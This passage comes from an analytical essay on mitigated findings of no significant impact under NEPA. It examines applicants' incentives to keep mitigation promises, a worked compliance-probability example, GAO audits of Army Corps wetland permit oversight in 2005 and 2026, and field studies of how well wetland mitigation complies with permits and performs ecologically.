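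The agencies argued in their defense that an applicant who wants to avoid an EIS may volunteer more mitigation than an agency could demand after completing one. Rawlins calls this conjecture, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe what Longhorn would have offered otherwise. The argument still has some merit, because the Office of Pipeline Safety had no power to prescribe the pipeline's route, and an EIS would not have given it that power.

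Few EAs are close to the length of Longhorn's, which ran to 1,200 pages. CEQ's 1997 study reported that the decision to write an EA instead of an EIS was the most common source of conflict and litigation under NEPA. It also reported that skipping public comment could create mistrust and end in delay, so an agency that does this can lose some of the time it hoped to save.

### Who gains from a promise, and when

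A penalty default gives people a reason to promise mitigation, but they also need a reason to carry it out. Karkkainen himself noted that because NEPA requires no follow-up, actual impacts stay undisclosed and nobody can be sure that they remain below the threshold. *Making the Connection* (Boling, 2010) makes much the same complaint. Boling, a senior CEQ lawyer writing in a personal capacity, expected the vast majority of almost 1,000 EAs then under way for economic stimulus projects to end in FONSIs with mitigation.

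Before the Corps approves the marsh road, everyone involved has a reason to favor generous mitigation promises. The county wants its permit soon. The Corps wants a finding that will survive a lawsuit, and stronger measures make the finding easier to defend. The neighbors want the marsh to stay wet, and they have some leverage because they can threaten to delay the road with a lawsuit.

Once the Corps signs, the county has what it wanted, and the culverts would only cost it money. The Corps's staff have other applications to review, and checking for failures might show that their own prediction was wrong. The neighbors have lost most of their leverage and may not know how many culverts there should be.

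Suppose avoiding an EIS is worth $3 million to the county, the culverts cost $2 million, and a county caught without them would pay $5 million in penalties and repairs. If inspectors catch one offender in five, leaving the culverts out costs $1 million on average, half the price of installing them. Installing them is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught exceeds two in five.

Weak enforcement also inflates the promises. If the culverts cost $4 million instead, a county that meant to install them would do better to accept the EIS, but one with no intention of installing them could still come out ahead by promising them. So a long list of measures is poor evidence that the penalty default is working. *Mitigation Under NEPA* (Fristik 2012) gives an example of how loosely such lists can be drawn up. Fristik, a Department of Agriculture official, looked at reports on water and sewer projects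 financed by the department's Rural Development agency. The preparers seemed to feel that they had to list some mitigation even where their analysis had found nothing to mitigate.

Several things discourage applicants from breaking mitigation promises. A state highway department that needs a new Corps permit every few months has good reason to protect its reputation, and the Corps can scrutinize its next application more closely. Breaking a promise that is a permit condition also carries a penalty. Rural Development has leverage as a lender, and Fristik reports that it must write required mitigation into its financing agreements and construction contracts. The Army's rules for its own projects went further and called for a penalty clause in the contract, which gives the contractor, who is on site and wants to be paid, a reason to do the work.

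These restraints probably work much better on some applicants than on others. A developer who sets up a company to build one subdivision may never need another permit. Repeat dealings can also make an agency lenient, if its staff want to stay on good terms with an applicant they see every month. And a highway department's reputation will not suffer from failures that nobody records.

### An illustration with numbers

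A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether applicants keep their promises. Suppose a project would have an effect of 100 without mitigation, and the agency treats anything above 30 as significant. The applicant promises a measure that would remove 80 percent of the effect, so the agency expects a residual effect of 20 and signs a mitigated FONSI.

Suppose applicants carry out the measure with probability *p* and otherwise do nothing. The expected effect is 20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 80*p*, which is 30 or less only if *p* is at least 0.875. The table applies the formula to 1,000 such projects.

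| Probability that the applicant carries out the measure (*p*) | Average effect | Projects left at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 100 |
| 0.875 | 30 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 500 |

The average can mislead because each project in the table has an effect of either 20 or 100. When *p* is 0.9, the average of 28 looks acceptable, but 100 projects still have an effect of 100, which is more than three times the threshold for significance. Together, they cause over a third of all the harm. NEPA applies to each action separately, so the Corps cannot excuse drying out one marsh because nine others stayed wet.

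Many applicants will do part of what they promised. If the benefit is proportional to the work, a county that lays six of its ten culverts removes 48 points of harm and leaves 52, which is still significant. Laying nine culverts leaves 28 and laying eight leaves 36, so the county can omit one culvert but not two. If half of all applicants do the whole job and the rest do half of it, the average effect is 40 instead of 60.

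The benefits of mitigation are often not proportional to the work done. The first six culverts a builder installs might carry nearly all the water, while a fence meant to keep deer off a road may do almost nothing if the builder leaves a gap at the main crossing. A compliance rate alone therefore doesn't determine the amount of harm. If builders met 80 percent of their permit conditions, they could have caused very little damage or a great deal, depending on which conditions they ignored.

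The 80 percent effectiveness is also a forecast. If the measure removes only 60 percent of the effect, the residual effect is 40, and the finding is wrong even if every applicant carries out the promised mitigation in full. Projects can also cause serious damage together even when the finding for each one is correct, a danger that CEQ raised in 1997. Five roads across the same marsh, each with a residual effect of 20, could together do as much harm as one road with no mitigation.

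Karkkainen and his critics can both be right about these numbers. When *p* is 0.5, half of the findings are false, yet the average effect of 60 is well below the 100 that would result if agencies wrote an EIS for every project and then approved them all without mitigation. But agencies would require the measure in some of those cases, often because another statute demands it. The mitigated FONSI therefore does less harm on average only if *p* is higher than the chance that, after an EIS, the agency would have adopted the measure *and* the applicant would have carried it out. This comparison leaves out the better route that an EIS might have turned up. Neither side has good evidence on which probability is higher.

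### Checking the forecast afterwards

Karkkainen proposed keeping the incentive and adding monitoring after construction, adjustment of measures that fall short, and a new "contingent FONSI" that would remain subject to verification and correction. An applicant would then still have something to lose after the FONSI is signed. Glicksman (2022), a law review article on how federal agencies manage public land, lists what such a scheme needs: goals, baseline conditions, triggers for changing course, monitoring and evaluation, and the adaptive measures themselves. For the marsh, a trigger could be a difference in water level at which the county must add culverts.

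Rawlins fears that this would make matters worse. Officials who can promise to fix problems later may find it easier to dismiss uncertainty now. The agency may also lose its authority over the project once it has issued the permit, and by then the best alternatives, such as a different route, are no longer available. Monitoring also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. In 1999 a pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, and killed three young people. An inspection tool had detected a problem at that spot, but people had judged it insignificant.

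These are good reasons to avoid vague plans, and to avoid adaptive schemes altogether where one failure could kill people. They seem weaker for the marsh road, where water levels change slowly and the county can add a culvert later. A contingent FONSI with a fixed trigger would also address the worry about lost authority if the agency writes the trigger into the permit.

In comments on proposed changes to CEQ's rules, ConservAmerica argues that courts should let major projects go ahead despite minor faults in the review, provided that developers mitigate the risks and that systems for inspection, monitoring, insurance and liability are in place. In principle, liability corrects the timing problem because the developer pays when harm occurs, but this works only if the developer can pay. The judge in the Longhorn case noted with alarm that the company was a limited partnership with only $15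 million of liability insurance.

### Making mitigation mandatory

A more direct proposal is to require mitigation by law. Haugrud (2009) argued for this in *Perspectives on NEPA*, giving his own views while he headed a section of the Justice Department's environment division. He observed that NEPA encourages mitigation only in a "somewhat backhanded way", through the wish to avoid an EIS. He compared this with California's duty to mitigate or avoid significant effects whenever feasible. Congress would have to amend NEPA to create a similar federal duty.

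A general duty to mitigate would also apply to applicants whose projects go through an environmental impact statement (EIS). That would weaken the argument that mitigated FONSIs are worthwhile despite their faults because they obtain measures an agency could not otherwise require.

One objection to a duty to carry out feasible mitigation is that applicants would have to pay for the measures, and everyone involved would have to argue about which ones are feasible. California's experience suggests that such a duty also depends heavily on the courts. The legislature added one in 1976, but *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court* (1978) reported that a state court had already read the law in a way that seemed to limit its force. Still, an agency that has identified a significant effect and a feasible remedy has already done much of the expensive work, so the extra cost would fall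 mainly on applicants who would otherwise have left the harm unmitigated.

The other objection is that people promise less, and less candidly, when the law will hold them to their promises. If the duty applied only to significant effects, agencies would have a new reason to call effects insignificant. Applicants might offer only measures they were sure of, in the vaguest terms the agency would accept. The Longhorn case hints at this, since the company declined to commit to a calculated probability of failure because the evaluations were too uncertain. Wood's waterway story suggests the same, although it concerns extra review rather than extra duties.

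Losing some of these promises would matter little, because the applicants least willing to sign a binding promise are probably the least likely to keep it. Losing honest attempts at something difficult would be worse. A county might be willing to try turning farmland back into marsh but unwilling to guarantee ten thriving acres. The law could make the work mandatory and set a fallback in advance in case the marsh fails, such as buying and protecting existing wetland elsewhere. The county would then know its worst case, and the Corps would have less reason to pretend that success was certain.

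Even so, a duty to adopt mitigation would mostly increase the number of promises. In the illustration above, it would apply a measure that is 80 percent effective to more projects without changing *p*. Raising *p* requires inspectors, clear permit conditions and penalties larger than the cost of doing the work. Agencies could use all of these for mitigated FONSIs without making mitigation mandatory everywhere.

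## What planning and agency files show about follow-up

Whether mitigated FONSIs do less harm than the alternative depends largely on *p*, the chance that an applicant carries out the promised measure. The easiest evidence to find is in the paperwork. A permit shows whether the promise became binding, and the agency's project file should show whether anyone checked that it was kept.

In its 1997 study of NEPA, CEQ reported that it had surveyed federal agencies and estimated that they were writing about 50,000 EAs a year by 1993. In 1995, agencies produced 608 EISs, counting drafts and supplements, down from about 2,000 in 1973. CEQ also reported that mitigated FONSIs were becoming more common, and that some agencies that committed to mitigation did not check whether it was carried out or whether it worked.

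If one EA in ten ended in a mitigated FONSI, agencies were accepting some 5,000 sets of promises a year. But CEQ had little evidence of what became of them. Its study relied on surveys, meetings and the views of people who worked with the law, not on an audit of project files, and it put more effort into finding weaknesses than strengths. Its evidence that mitigated FONSIs were increasing was a 1992 survey and the informal opinions of officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It gave no figure for monitoring, and its phrase "not all agencies" would be true whether one agency in ten or nine in ten skipped the checks.

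### Promises that never reach the permit

The culverts promised for the marsh road first had to become a binding condition. In *Impact Mitigation in EIA*, Tinker, Cobb and colleagues measured how often proposed measures become binding in England. A developer there whose project is likely to have major effects submits an environmental impact statement with the application for planning permission, but the statement does not bind the developer. The local planning authority can make a measure binding by writing it into the permission as a condition. It can also negotiate a planning obligation, a legal agreement that suits long-term work or work outside the site.

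The study covered 40 approved applications from four counties in eastern England between 1988 and 2003, 25 of them for mineral extraction or waste facilities. The researchers checked whether each of the 1,650 mitigation measures in the statements appeared in the planning decision. Planning authorities had turned 686 of the measures (42 percent) into conditions and 133 (8 percent) into obligations. The remaining 831 (50 percent) were neither, so developers could choose whether to carry them out.

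Some of the omissions may be harmless. A project's design can change between the statement and the permission and leave a measure with nothing to mitigate. The statements also proposed an average of about 41 measures per project. Making every one a condition might produce an unmanageable permission, so an authority has reason to concentrate on the important ones. The authorities also imposed 638 conditions and 92 obligations that did not come from the statements. Some of these probably came from consultations with expert bodies and others from standard lists, and a few may have protected the environment better than the measures the authorities left out.

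Part of the gap probably exists because some of the 831 were too vague for anyone to enforce. Tinker and colleagues cite government research showing that an authority cannot validly require a developer to build "in accordance with" a statement unless the statement is precise about the measures. That research, published in 1997, called for guidance on good practice, but Tinker and colleagues found no significant change in how authorities treated mitigation afterwards.

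The 50 percent figure gives every measure equal weight. A missing plan to protect groundwater counts the same as a missing hedge, so authorities may have secured much more or much less than half of the proposed protection. A single researcher classified all the measures, which kept the classification consistent but meant that nobody else checked it for mistakes. English authorities can also approve projects that will do significant harm, so their decisions do not rely on mitigation in the way a mitigated FONSI does. An American agency that left out a measure behind such a finding would lose its means of enforcing the promise the finding depends on.

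### Corps permits as a stand-in

Neither CEQ nor any of the auditors discussed below tracked a set of mitigated FONSIs to see what happened after each one. The nearest substitute is the Corps's permits for filling wetlands. In 1997 CEQ named the Corps as one of five agencies that together wrote more than 80 percent of all EAs. In the Playa Vista case, a Corps EA led to a mitigated FONSI that relied on permit conditions. In such cases, the FONSI and the permit depend on the same promise, so any evidence of follow-up should be in the permit file.

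These permit files correspond only loosely to mitigated FONSIs, though. GAO has audited the files twice and did not report either time how each project's NEPA review had ended. Some of the permits may have followed a full EIS. Others may have been for projects whose effects would have been insignificant even without the mitigation. In that case, a permit holder who did none of the mitigation would have violated the permit, but the FONSI would still have been correct.

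GAO also looked only at compensatory mitigation. If it had audited the marsh road, it would have looked for reports on the ten acres of new marsh but not on the culverts, which matter more because they keep 120 acres wet.

### What GAO found in 2005

For GAO's *Wetlands Protection* (2005), auditors visited seven of the Corps's 38 districts. Those seven accounted for over two-thirds of the compensatory mitigation required in fiscal year 2003 under individual permits, which the Corps typically issues for projects that may have substantial impacts. The auditors chose permits from fiscal year 2000 so that permit holders would have had several years to start work. They checked each file for a monitoring report from the permit holder and for evidence that the Corps had inspected the site.

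They also reviewed two arrangements that let a permit holder pay someone else to do the mitigation. A mitigation bank, usually a private company, restores wetlands and sells credits for them. The sponsor of an in-lieu-fee arrangement, often a public body or nonprofit, collects payments from several permit holders and restores wetlands later.

| | Permit holder does the work | Mitigation banks | In-lieu-fee arrangements |
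|---|---|---|---|
| Files or arrangements reviewed | 152 | 85 | 12 |
| Corps required monitoring reports | 89 | 60 | 6 |
| At least one required report received | 21 | 42 | 5 |
| At least one inspection | 23 | 31 | 5 |

When permit holders did their own mitigation, the Corps had a report for 24 percent of the permits that required one and had inspected 15 percent of the 152 sites. In 63 cases, it had not asked for a report. GAO's district figures add up to 39 files with a report or an inspection, 14 of them from the Wilmington district in North Carolina. In the other six districts, about four in five files showed neither.

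Some of the unchecked projects were large. The Corps allowed a developer to fill more than 430 acres of Florida wetland for a golf community, provided that the developer enhanced over 1,000 acres of wetland, created another 13 and filed annual reports for five years. The file contained no reports and no record of an inspection. Both were also missing from the file for a Louisiana permit that required a new 710-acre marsh. In another case, a Corps official visited the site of a new store in December 2000 and found the building almost finished and the wetland work still under way. The official recommended a return visit, but nothing in the file suggests that one took place.

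These files show that the Corps did not oversee the work, but they do not show that the permit holders failed to do it. The Louisiana permit holder may have created all 710 acres without ever writing to the Corps. GAO concluded that the districts could not tell whether mitigation had taken place on thousands of acres.

GAO did not say what the 23 inspections found. Even if all 23 found the work complete, the share of the 152 permit holders who did their mitigation could be anywhere from 15 percent, if none of the others did it, to 100 percent. In the earlier illustration, at least 87.5 percent of applicants had to carry out the measure to keep the average effect below the threshold of significance. It is impossible to tell from the Corps's files whether real permit holders did better or worse than that.

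A report in the file is also limited evidence of follow-up. The permit holder or bank supplies it, and the Corps had not specified what it should contain. Some reports had over 50 pages, with water levels, plant surveys and photographs, while others were a few pages long and had little information about the site. GAO counted a file as having a report if it contained at least one, even if the permit required five.

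The districts' records were poor. Jacksonville could not find complete files for 13 of the 55 permits GAO sampled there, and Charleston and St. Paul had also lost some. New Orleans could not identify the relevant permits in its database, so its officials chose which ones GAO would see. GAO thought the missing files might mean that actual oversight was even lower, though some reports may have been misplaced. Because of these gaps, GAO did not project its results even to the seven districts as a whole. But the Corps official in charge of the national program said the findings would probably hold elsewhere.

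### Why the Corps rarely checked or punished

The Corps's instructions help explain the results. According to GAO, the Corps called inspections essential and told districts to inspect a "relatively high percentage" of sites, but it also ranked inspections as low-priority work, to be done only after districts met targets for tasks such as issuing permits. District officials said they had once been told they would lose funding if they spent too much on low-priority work. This fits the earlier argument about incentives, since applicants will complain about delayed permits, while a missed inspection may go unnoticed. GAO had found the same emphasis on processing permits in 1988 and 1993.

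The seven districts took no enforcement actions in fiscal year 2003 to make anyone comply with a permit. The data left out permits that the Corps had suspended or revoked, but a manager at its headquarters said that it rarely did either. District officials preferred to negotiate, and they told GAO that permit holders usually agreed to correct violations. That may well be true of the violations they knew about, but the Corps had inspected about one site in seven and could not negotiate over violations it had not found.

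Officials had practical reasons to avoid formal penalties. One estimated that referring a case to the Justice Department could take up several months of staff time. The Corps could impose fines of up to $27,500 itself, but the money went to the Treasury and did not pay for restoring the wetland. Negotiated remedies did not always restore wetland either. In one district, officials said that a permit holder might develop a traveling exhibit to teach schoolchildren about the value of wetlands.

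Several permits did not say what mitigation the holder had to do or by when, which left the Corps with nothing to enforce. All 21 Minnesota banks in the review operated without a formal agreement with the Corps, so the two sides had never settled what would happen if a bank failed to provide the required mitigation. In New Orleans, an in-lieu-fee arrangement had collected about $1 million since 1994, but officials could give GAO no other information about how they oversaw it.

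In the earlier example with invented costs, the culverts were worth installing only if the chance of getting caught exceeded two in five. An inspection rate of 15 percent with hardly any penalties falls well short of that. If most permit holders did their mitigation anyway, it was probably because of reputation, conscience or fear of a lawsuit.

### The 2008 rule

Congress directed the Corps in a 2003 law to set standards for compensatory mitigation, and the Corps and EPA did so in a joint rule in 2008. According to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026), the rule requires every mitigation plan to contain 12 components, including baseline information, a work plan, measurable or observable performance standards, monitoring requirements and a long-term management plan for the site. The plan must also normally include financial assurances, such as a bond or an escrow account, to pay for finishing or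 replacing the project if the responsible party cannot or will not do so.

The rule also ranks the ways of providing mitigation. A permit holder should normally buy credits from a mitigation bank. If no bank credits are available in the watershed, it should use an in-lieu-fee program, and it should do the work itself only if neither option exists. The Corps can depart from this order if another choice would be better for the environment.

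The rule puts banks first partly because a bank secures its land and begins improving the site to generate credits, so at least part of the replacement wetland should exist when the permit holder pays. The bank also takes over legal responsibility for the result, and it needs the Corps's continued approval to sell credits. Under this rule, the county in the marsh example would probably buy credits instead of flooding its own farmland, but it would still have to install the culverts itself.

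In-lieu-fee programs have less of this advantage, because the sponsor collects the money before it does the work.

### What GAO found in 2026

In April 2026, GAO published an audit of 85 files from the Jacksonville, Omaha and St. Paul districts, covering 28 mitigation banks, 27 in-lieu-fee sites and 30 projects by permit holders. GAO concluded that oversight in these districts was generally better than in the ones it had visited for the 2005 audit.

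All the permits and bank agreements now required monitoring reports. Every bank with at least a year of active monitoring had submitted one or more, as had nearly all the permit holders in Omaha and St. Paul. Jacksonville's files on permit holders were less complete. Officials there said they receive hundreds of reports a year and don't have enough staff to check that every one arrives, so they concentrate on the riskier projects.

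The Corps had inspected all or nearly all of the banks that had completed a year of monitoring. St. Paul had also inspected all of its in-lieu-fee sites and nearly all of its permit holders' projects, but GAO found less evidence of such inspections in the other two districts.

The Corps still preferred negotiation, but GAO did find some enforcement. In July 2016 an inspection of a Jacksonville bank found so many invasive plants that the site did not meet its performance standards. The Corps suspended all the bank's credit sales. The bank produced a plan and began removing the plants, and the Corps let it resume sales after another inspection in December. Suspending sales gives the Corps much stronger leverage than it has over a permit holder who has finished building. It can fine such a permit holder up to $68,446 a day for each violation, but it can no longer withhold anything the permit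 holder wants, unless the permit holder will need another permit.

The weaknesses were in the content of the plans. One bank's file estimated a range of costs, including construction, maintenance and monitoring, and contained a trust fund agreement to cover them. Other files gave a dollar amount without explaining it, or discussed financial assurances in general terms unrelated to the project. Someone who checks only that a bond exists would accept one that covers half the cost of a failed marsh. Plans for long-term management varied just as much, and officials were unsure how many years those plans had to cover.

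GAO also found that nearly all of the files contained measurable or observable performance standards, but in several of them the monitoring reports used different standards from the original plan or omitted some. District officials said they sometimes adjust a standard that turns out to be unrealistic, for instance after a drought, and that may be sensible. But if the standards change, a site can pass its final check without providing what the Corps counted on when it issued the permit.

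### Why the two audits do not show a national trend

GAO's two audits are weak evidence that the Corps went from inspecting 15 percent of sites in 2005 to inspecting most of them in 2026, and GAO generally avoided such comparisons. It chose the districts and files differently each time, and it did not design either sample to represent the country. Permit holders' own projects, which had received the least oversight in both audits, made up 61 percent of the files in 2005 and 35 percent in 2026. GAO also described its 2026 results with terms such as "nearly all," which means anything from 76 to 99 percent, and some of the groups had only eight or nine files.

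Part of the apparent improvement may also come from better record-keeping, because electronic reports are harder to lose than paper ones. The three districts began moving to electronic permit files around 2017, which is why GAO started with permits from that year. GAO went back to the districts to ask about missing documents, twice in St. Paul and once in each of the other two.

The comparison within St. Paul, which was in both audits, is more persuasive. In 2005 its files contained evidence of an inspection for 1 of 31 permits. In 2026 GAO found inspections for nearly all of nine permit holders' projects, which by GAO's definition means seven or eight. Those nine were most of the 13 projects in the district that met GAO's criteria. A change that large is hard to explain by sampling or better filing alone. Jacksonville's record, however, is a reason not to generalize from St. Paul. In 2005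 Jacksonville had received reports for 11 of the 16 permits that required them, the best record of any district, but in 2026 it was the only district whose permit holders' files did not consistently contain reports.

St. Paul also provided the closest thing to a compliance rate in either audit. Around 2023 it formed a team to review all 135 of its banks and in-lieu-fee sites, and officials told GAO that about 75 percent of those in active monitoring were mostly or fully compliant. That implies about a quarter were not, even in a district paying unusual attention. The figure is the district's own and excludes permit holders who do their own mitigation. "Mostly compliant" could also cover anything from a missing fence to a missing acre.

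Progress at headquarters has been slower. As of March 2026, the Corps had fully carried out only one of GAO's three recommendations from 2005, which was to make sure that banks and in-lieu-fee programs had approved agreements. GAO did not count the other two as done. They called for clearer guidance and for goals for reviewing reports and inspecting sites. Congress had also asked GAO to study how promptly mitigation starts and finishes, but GAO could not because the Corps does not keep comprehensive data and its regulations do not require permit holders to report when they begin. The Army agreed with GAO's new recommendation for guidance on financial assurances, long-term management and performance standards, but GAO lists that recommendation as open.

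### When agencies count promises as results

Other audits suggest the problem extends beyond wetland permits. EPA reviews other agencies' draft EISs and recommends ways to reduce harm. For 2012 it reported that agencies had "mitigated" 75 percent of the significant impacts it had identified, against a target of 70 percent. According to EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (2013), EPA scored an impact as mitigated if the agency agreed in its final EIS to address one of EPA's comments. EPA had no system for finding out whether the agency then did anything.

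The inspector general's staff looked at 10 of the 218 final EISs from 2012 and found that EPA's comments had led to real changes in most of them, including one project that switched to a process needing less water. But EPA staff considered their job finished once the final EIS came out, and the agency cited limited resources as the reason for not following up. Three of the five regional managers interviewed thought EPA should follow up on selected projects, and EPA agreed to plan for such checks as its resources allowed. Agencies probably don't follow up more carefully on the many thousands of EAs, which get far less scrutiny than EISs.

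The Corps has had similar trouble with the levees, channels and other projects it builds itself. A 1986 law requires it to mitigate harm to fish and wildlife before or during construction, and a later law requires it to report its progress to Congress every year. In September 2024, GAO found that the Corps had delivered no report for any year after fiscal 2020. In the last one, the Corps said it had successfully completed mitigation for 47 projects since 2008, but it had no list of those projects, so nobody could verify the number. The law also requires the Corps to consult other agencies about whether mitigation has worked, and GAO found no record that it had done so for 17 of the 47.

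In its reports, the Corps also said that mitigation and construction were "generally progressing concurrently." GAO compared the percentages complete and found that mitigation had kept pace in only 49 to 64 percent of projects, depending on the year. This test is crude, since it counts a project as behind if it is 60 percent built with 58 percent of its mitigation done. The data were also unreliable, and one report gave three different acreages for the same project. Still, the Corps controls the work on these projects and must by law report on it. If its headquarters cannot say which of its own projects are finished, it probably knows little about the mitigation that thousands of permit holders have promised.

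Some projects never include a promise of mitigation. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2026) covers the 74 projects that the Corps submitted to Congress for authorization from 2020 through 2025. The Corps prepared mitigation plans for 22 and decided that the other 52 did not need one. Half of the projects had plans in 2022, but only one of 13 did in 2024. Fletcher's *US Army Corps of Engineers failed to explain drop in environmental mitigation* (2026) reports that none did in 2025.

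The Corps must tell Congress when it considers mitigation unnecessary because a project's effects will be negligible. GAO found that, for the 52 projects, the Corps generally had not clearly documented that decision or the reasons for it. GAO did not find that the projects needed mitigation. Nine were solely for restoring ecosystems or the environment. The other 43 involved navigation, flood control or protection from coastal storms, which Corps officials described as more likely to harm wildlife. Planners may have designed some of these to avoid harm from the start, but it is generally hard to tell from the reports Congress received whether they did so or overlooked the harm. Corps officials agreed that a clear summary could help Congress and the public, according to the overview of GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers*. The Army nevertheless rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance on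 the subject, five months after accepting one about mitigation by permit holders.

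## What site visits find

An empty Corps file might mean that a developer never built the wetland it promised, or that it built a good one and never reported it. Someone has to visit the site to find out. Researchers have visited several hundred wetland projects in the United States and 42 housing estates in England. At the wetland sites, developers had usually built something, but fewer projects met their permit terms, and fewer still worked as well as a natural wetland.

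### How a field audit works

*How to audit a new build housing development* (Chapman and Tait, 2026) explains to residents how to check an estate near them. The auditor finds the final versions of the planning conditions, landscaping plans and management plan, and lists everything the developer promised in them. The auditor then walks the site between late April and September, when the leaves show which trees are alive, and marks each item as present or absent. The auditor leaves out items that nobody can see. If three of the ten required bat boxes are in a fenced-off wood, the site gets a score out of seven.

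A wetland is harder to check, because a field can look like a marsh without being one. *Wetland Replacement in Massachusetts* (Jackson, Rhodes and McHugh, 2018) describes a fairly thorough procedure. At each site, investigators measured the area, recorded the plants at 100 points along randomly chosen lines, and dug a hole at least 16 inches deep to look for signs of waterlogged soil. For comparison, they also examined a nearby natural wetland, called a reference wetland.

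An audit can produce three separate results. For the ten acres of new marsh in the road example, they would be:

- Built: the county blocked the drains on the farmland and planted the field.
- Compliant: the marsh meets every condition in the permit, such as covering ten acres and having wetland plants on 75 percent of its surface within two years.
- Ecologically effective: the marsh stores floodwater, filters runoff and shelters wildlife about as well as the five acres under the road did.

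The county could achieve the first two without the third if the permit required the wrong things. It could also create an excellent marsh and still violate its permit by never submitting a report. Few studies measure ecological effectiveness directly, because the original wetland is usually gone by the time anyone visits. Most compare the new site with reference wetlands instead.

### Why compliance rates run from 18 to 69 percent

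Rebecca Kihslinger of the Environmental Law Institute, a research organization, reviewed the American evidence in the National Wetlands Newsletter (2008). Seven recent studies had measured how many sites met all their permit conditions, and five of those studies also reported an ecological result.

| Area studied | Met every permit condition | Ecologically successful |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles region | 69% | 29% |
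| New England | 67% | 17% |
| Pennsylvania | 60% | no figure |
| Orange County, California | 55% | 16% |
| California, statewide | 46% | 19% |
| Massachusetts | 43% | no figure |
| Michigan | 18% | 22% |

The New England and Los Angeles studies compared the new wetlands with those developers had destroyed. The other three ecological figures come from comparisons with reference wetlands. In New England, two-thirds of the sites met their permit conditions, but only about one in six adequately replaced the original wetland's functions. Michigan is the exception, with slightly more sites succeeding ecologically than meeting all their conditions.

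Some of the spread in the compliance column is probably real. In Michigan, only 29 percent of permits had resulted in the required amount of mitigation. But much of it may come from the all-or-nothing test, which gets harder to pass as a permit adds conditions. Suppose developers meet each condition nine times in ten, independently of the others. As in the four-step chain for the marsh road, about 66 percent of sites with four conditions would then pass, but only 19 percent of sites with sixteen would. That covers nearly the whole range in the table without any difference in how conscientious the developers were. (Real failures cluster, since a developer who builds nothing breaks most of the conditions at once, so the true effect is weaker.)

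In the California study, the rate of full compliance depended on which conditions the researchers used. They found that 46 percent of projects met every condition in the state's water-quality certification. Mitigation plans, where they existed, had longer lists of conditions, and only 16 percent of projects with plans complied fully with them. However, 42 percent scored at least 90 percent against those plans, which means many failures were narrow.

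Compliance also varies by type of condition. According to the National Wetlands Newsletter, developers most often neglect monitoring, reporting and long-term maintenance, and do better on vegetation. A study that counts a missing report as a violation will therefore find less compliance than one that inspects only the site itself. Researchers also differ in how they choose sites and how they handle lost files. For these reasons, 18 and 69 percent can't be treated as the lower and upper limits on a national compliance rate.

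The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, attempted a national assessment in 2001. It reported that developers carried out between 70 and 76 percent of the mitigation their permits required and concluded that the program was not achieving "no net loss" of wetlands, the national goal since 1989. A companion review that year by Turner and colleagues found that, on average, only 21 percent of sites passed various tests of ecological equivalence to the wetlands they replaced.

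Permits leave a large margin for failure. In the years before 2008, they required about 47,000 acres of mitigation a year for about 21,000 acres of permitted losses, so the country could break even if roughly 45 percent of the required acres fully replaced what was lost. If only 21 percent did, the program would replace fewer than 10,000 acres a year, less than half of the loss. This is a rough calculation, because the 21 percent is a share of sites, not acres, and a site that fails the test may still have some value.

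### Ponds in place of forests

Counting acres also hides changes in the kind of wetland. A study of 31 mitigation sites in Indiana found that attempts to create wet meadow failed 87 percent of the time and attempts to create forested wetland failed 71 percent, compared with 17 percent for shallow marsh and 4 percent for open water. In New Jersey, developers successfully replaced about one acre of forested wetland for every hundred they destroyed, and shallow marsh was the only type that increased.

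A contractor with an excavator can make a pond in a week, while a swamp forest needs the right water level for decades. A developer who fills a wooded swamp and digs a pond of the same size has done little for animals that need trees. The National Research Council noted that many projects had no wildlife criteria in their designs or performance standards, so a permit might not account for the loss.

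Mitigation banks had similar problems. In a review of 12 Ohio banks, a quarter of the area did not qualify as wetland. Researchers rated the vegetation as good on only 18 percent of the remaining area and found almost no pond-breeding salamanders or forest frogs. Florida's banks looked better, with 70 percent of 29 banks in the moderate to optimal range, but most of them had improved existing wetlands, many of which were already in good condition. Both studies predate the 2008 rule that made banks the Corps's preferred option, so they may not describe newer banks.

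### Compliance without success in California

The best evidence on how compliance relates to ecological condition comes from *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects Permitted Under Clean Water Act* (Ambrose, Callaway and Lee, 2007), the final version of the statewide California study in the table above. The researchers assessed 143 randomly selected files for projects that California had certified between 1991 and 2002. (A state must certify that a project needing a Corps permit will meet the state's water-quality standards.) They visited the mitigation sites for 129 of these files, 204 sites in all.

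Each condition received a score from 0 percent, for no attempt to comply, to 100 percent, for full compliance. The average score was 84 percent. Developers had fully met 73 percent of the conditions in the average file, and had met every condition in 46 percent of files. Requirements to pay a bank or another third party averaged 99 percent, while requirements to monitor the site and submit reports averaged about 59 percent.

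The researchers then used a standard field method to rate each site's surroundings, water supply, physical structure and plant life. To decide what counted as good, they applied the same method to 47 reference wetlands around the state. Mitigation was optimal in only 19 percent of the files, in the next category down in just over half, and marginal or poor in about a quarter.

Most developers did most of what the state asked, but most of the wetlands were mediocre. Compliance was only weakly related to wetland condition, accounting for about 13 percent of the variation, or 21 percent when compliance was measured as the share of requirements fully met. Whether a developer had created enough acres was almost unrelated to the wetlands' condition.

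Ambrose and colleagues blame the permits more than the developers. Certifications often contained a single requirement about acreage and rarely set performance standards. Where agencies did set standards, they focused on plants and neglected water, and the sites scored better on plants than on water. A developer could satisfy such a permit by planting the specified species and keeping them alive, even if the land did little to hold back floods or filter pollution.

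Acreage totals can also mislead. Developers permanently destroyed about 106 acres of wetland and created about 147, but 28 percent of individual projects still ended with less wetland than before, and about a quarter of all the mitigation acreage was dry enough to fall outside federal protection. The statewide gain is good for California's wetlands, but it would not support a finding of no significant impact for a project that reduced wetland acreage.

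The researchers found only 257 of the 429 files they looked for, and they excluded 13 of those because of possible violations, such as filling a wetland and doing no mitigation. Counting all 13 as failures would lower the full compliance rate from 46 percent to about 42 percent, but the rate among the 172 missing files is unknown.

The other gap concerns ecological effectiveness. The researchers had no measurements of the wetlands that developers had filled, some of which may also have been in poor condition. A mediocre new wetland might be a fair replacement for a polluted ditch. Ambrose and colleagues thought the projects had probably caused a net loss of wetland functions, but said their data could not prove it.

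### Massachusetts before and after new guidance

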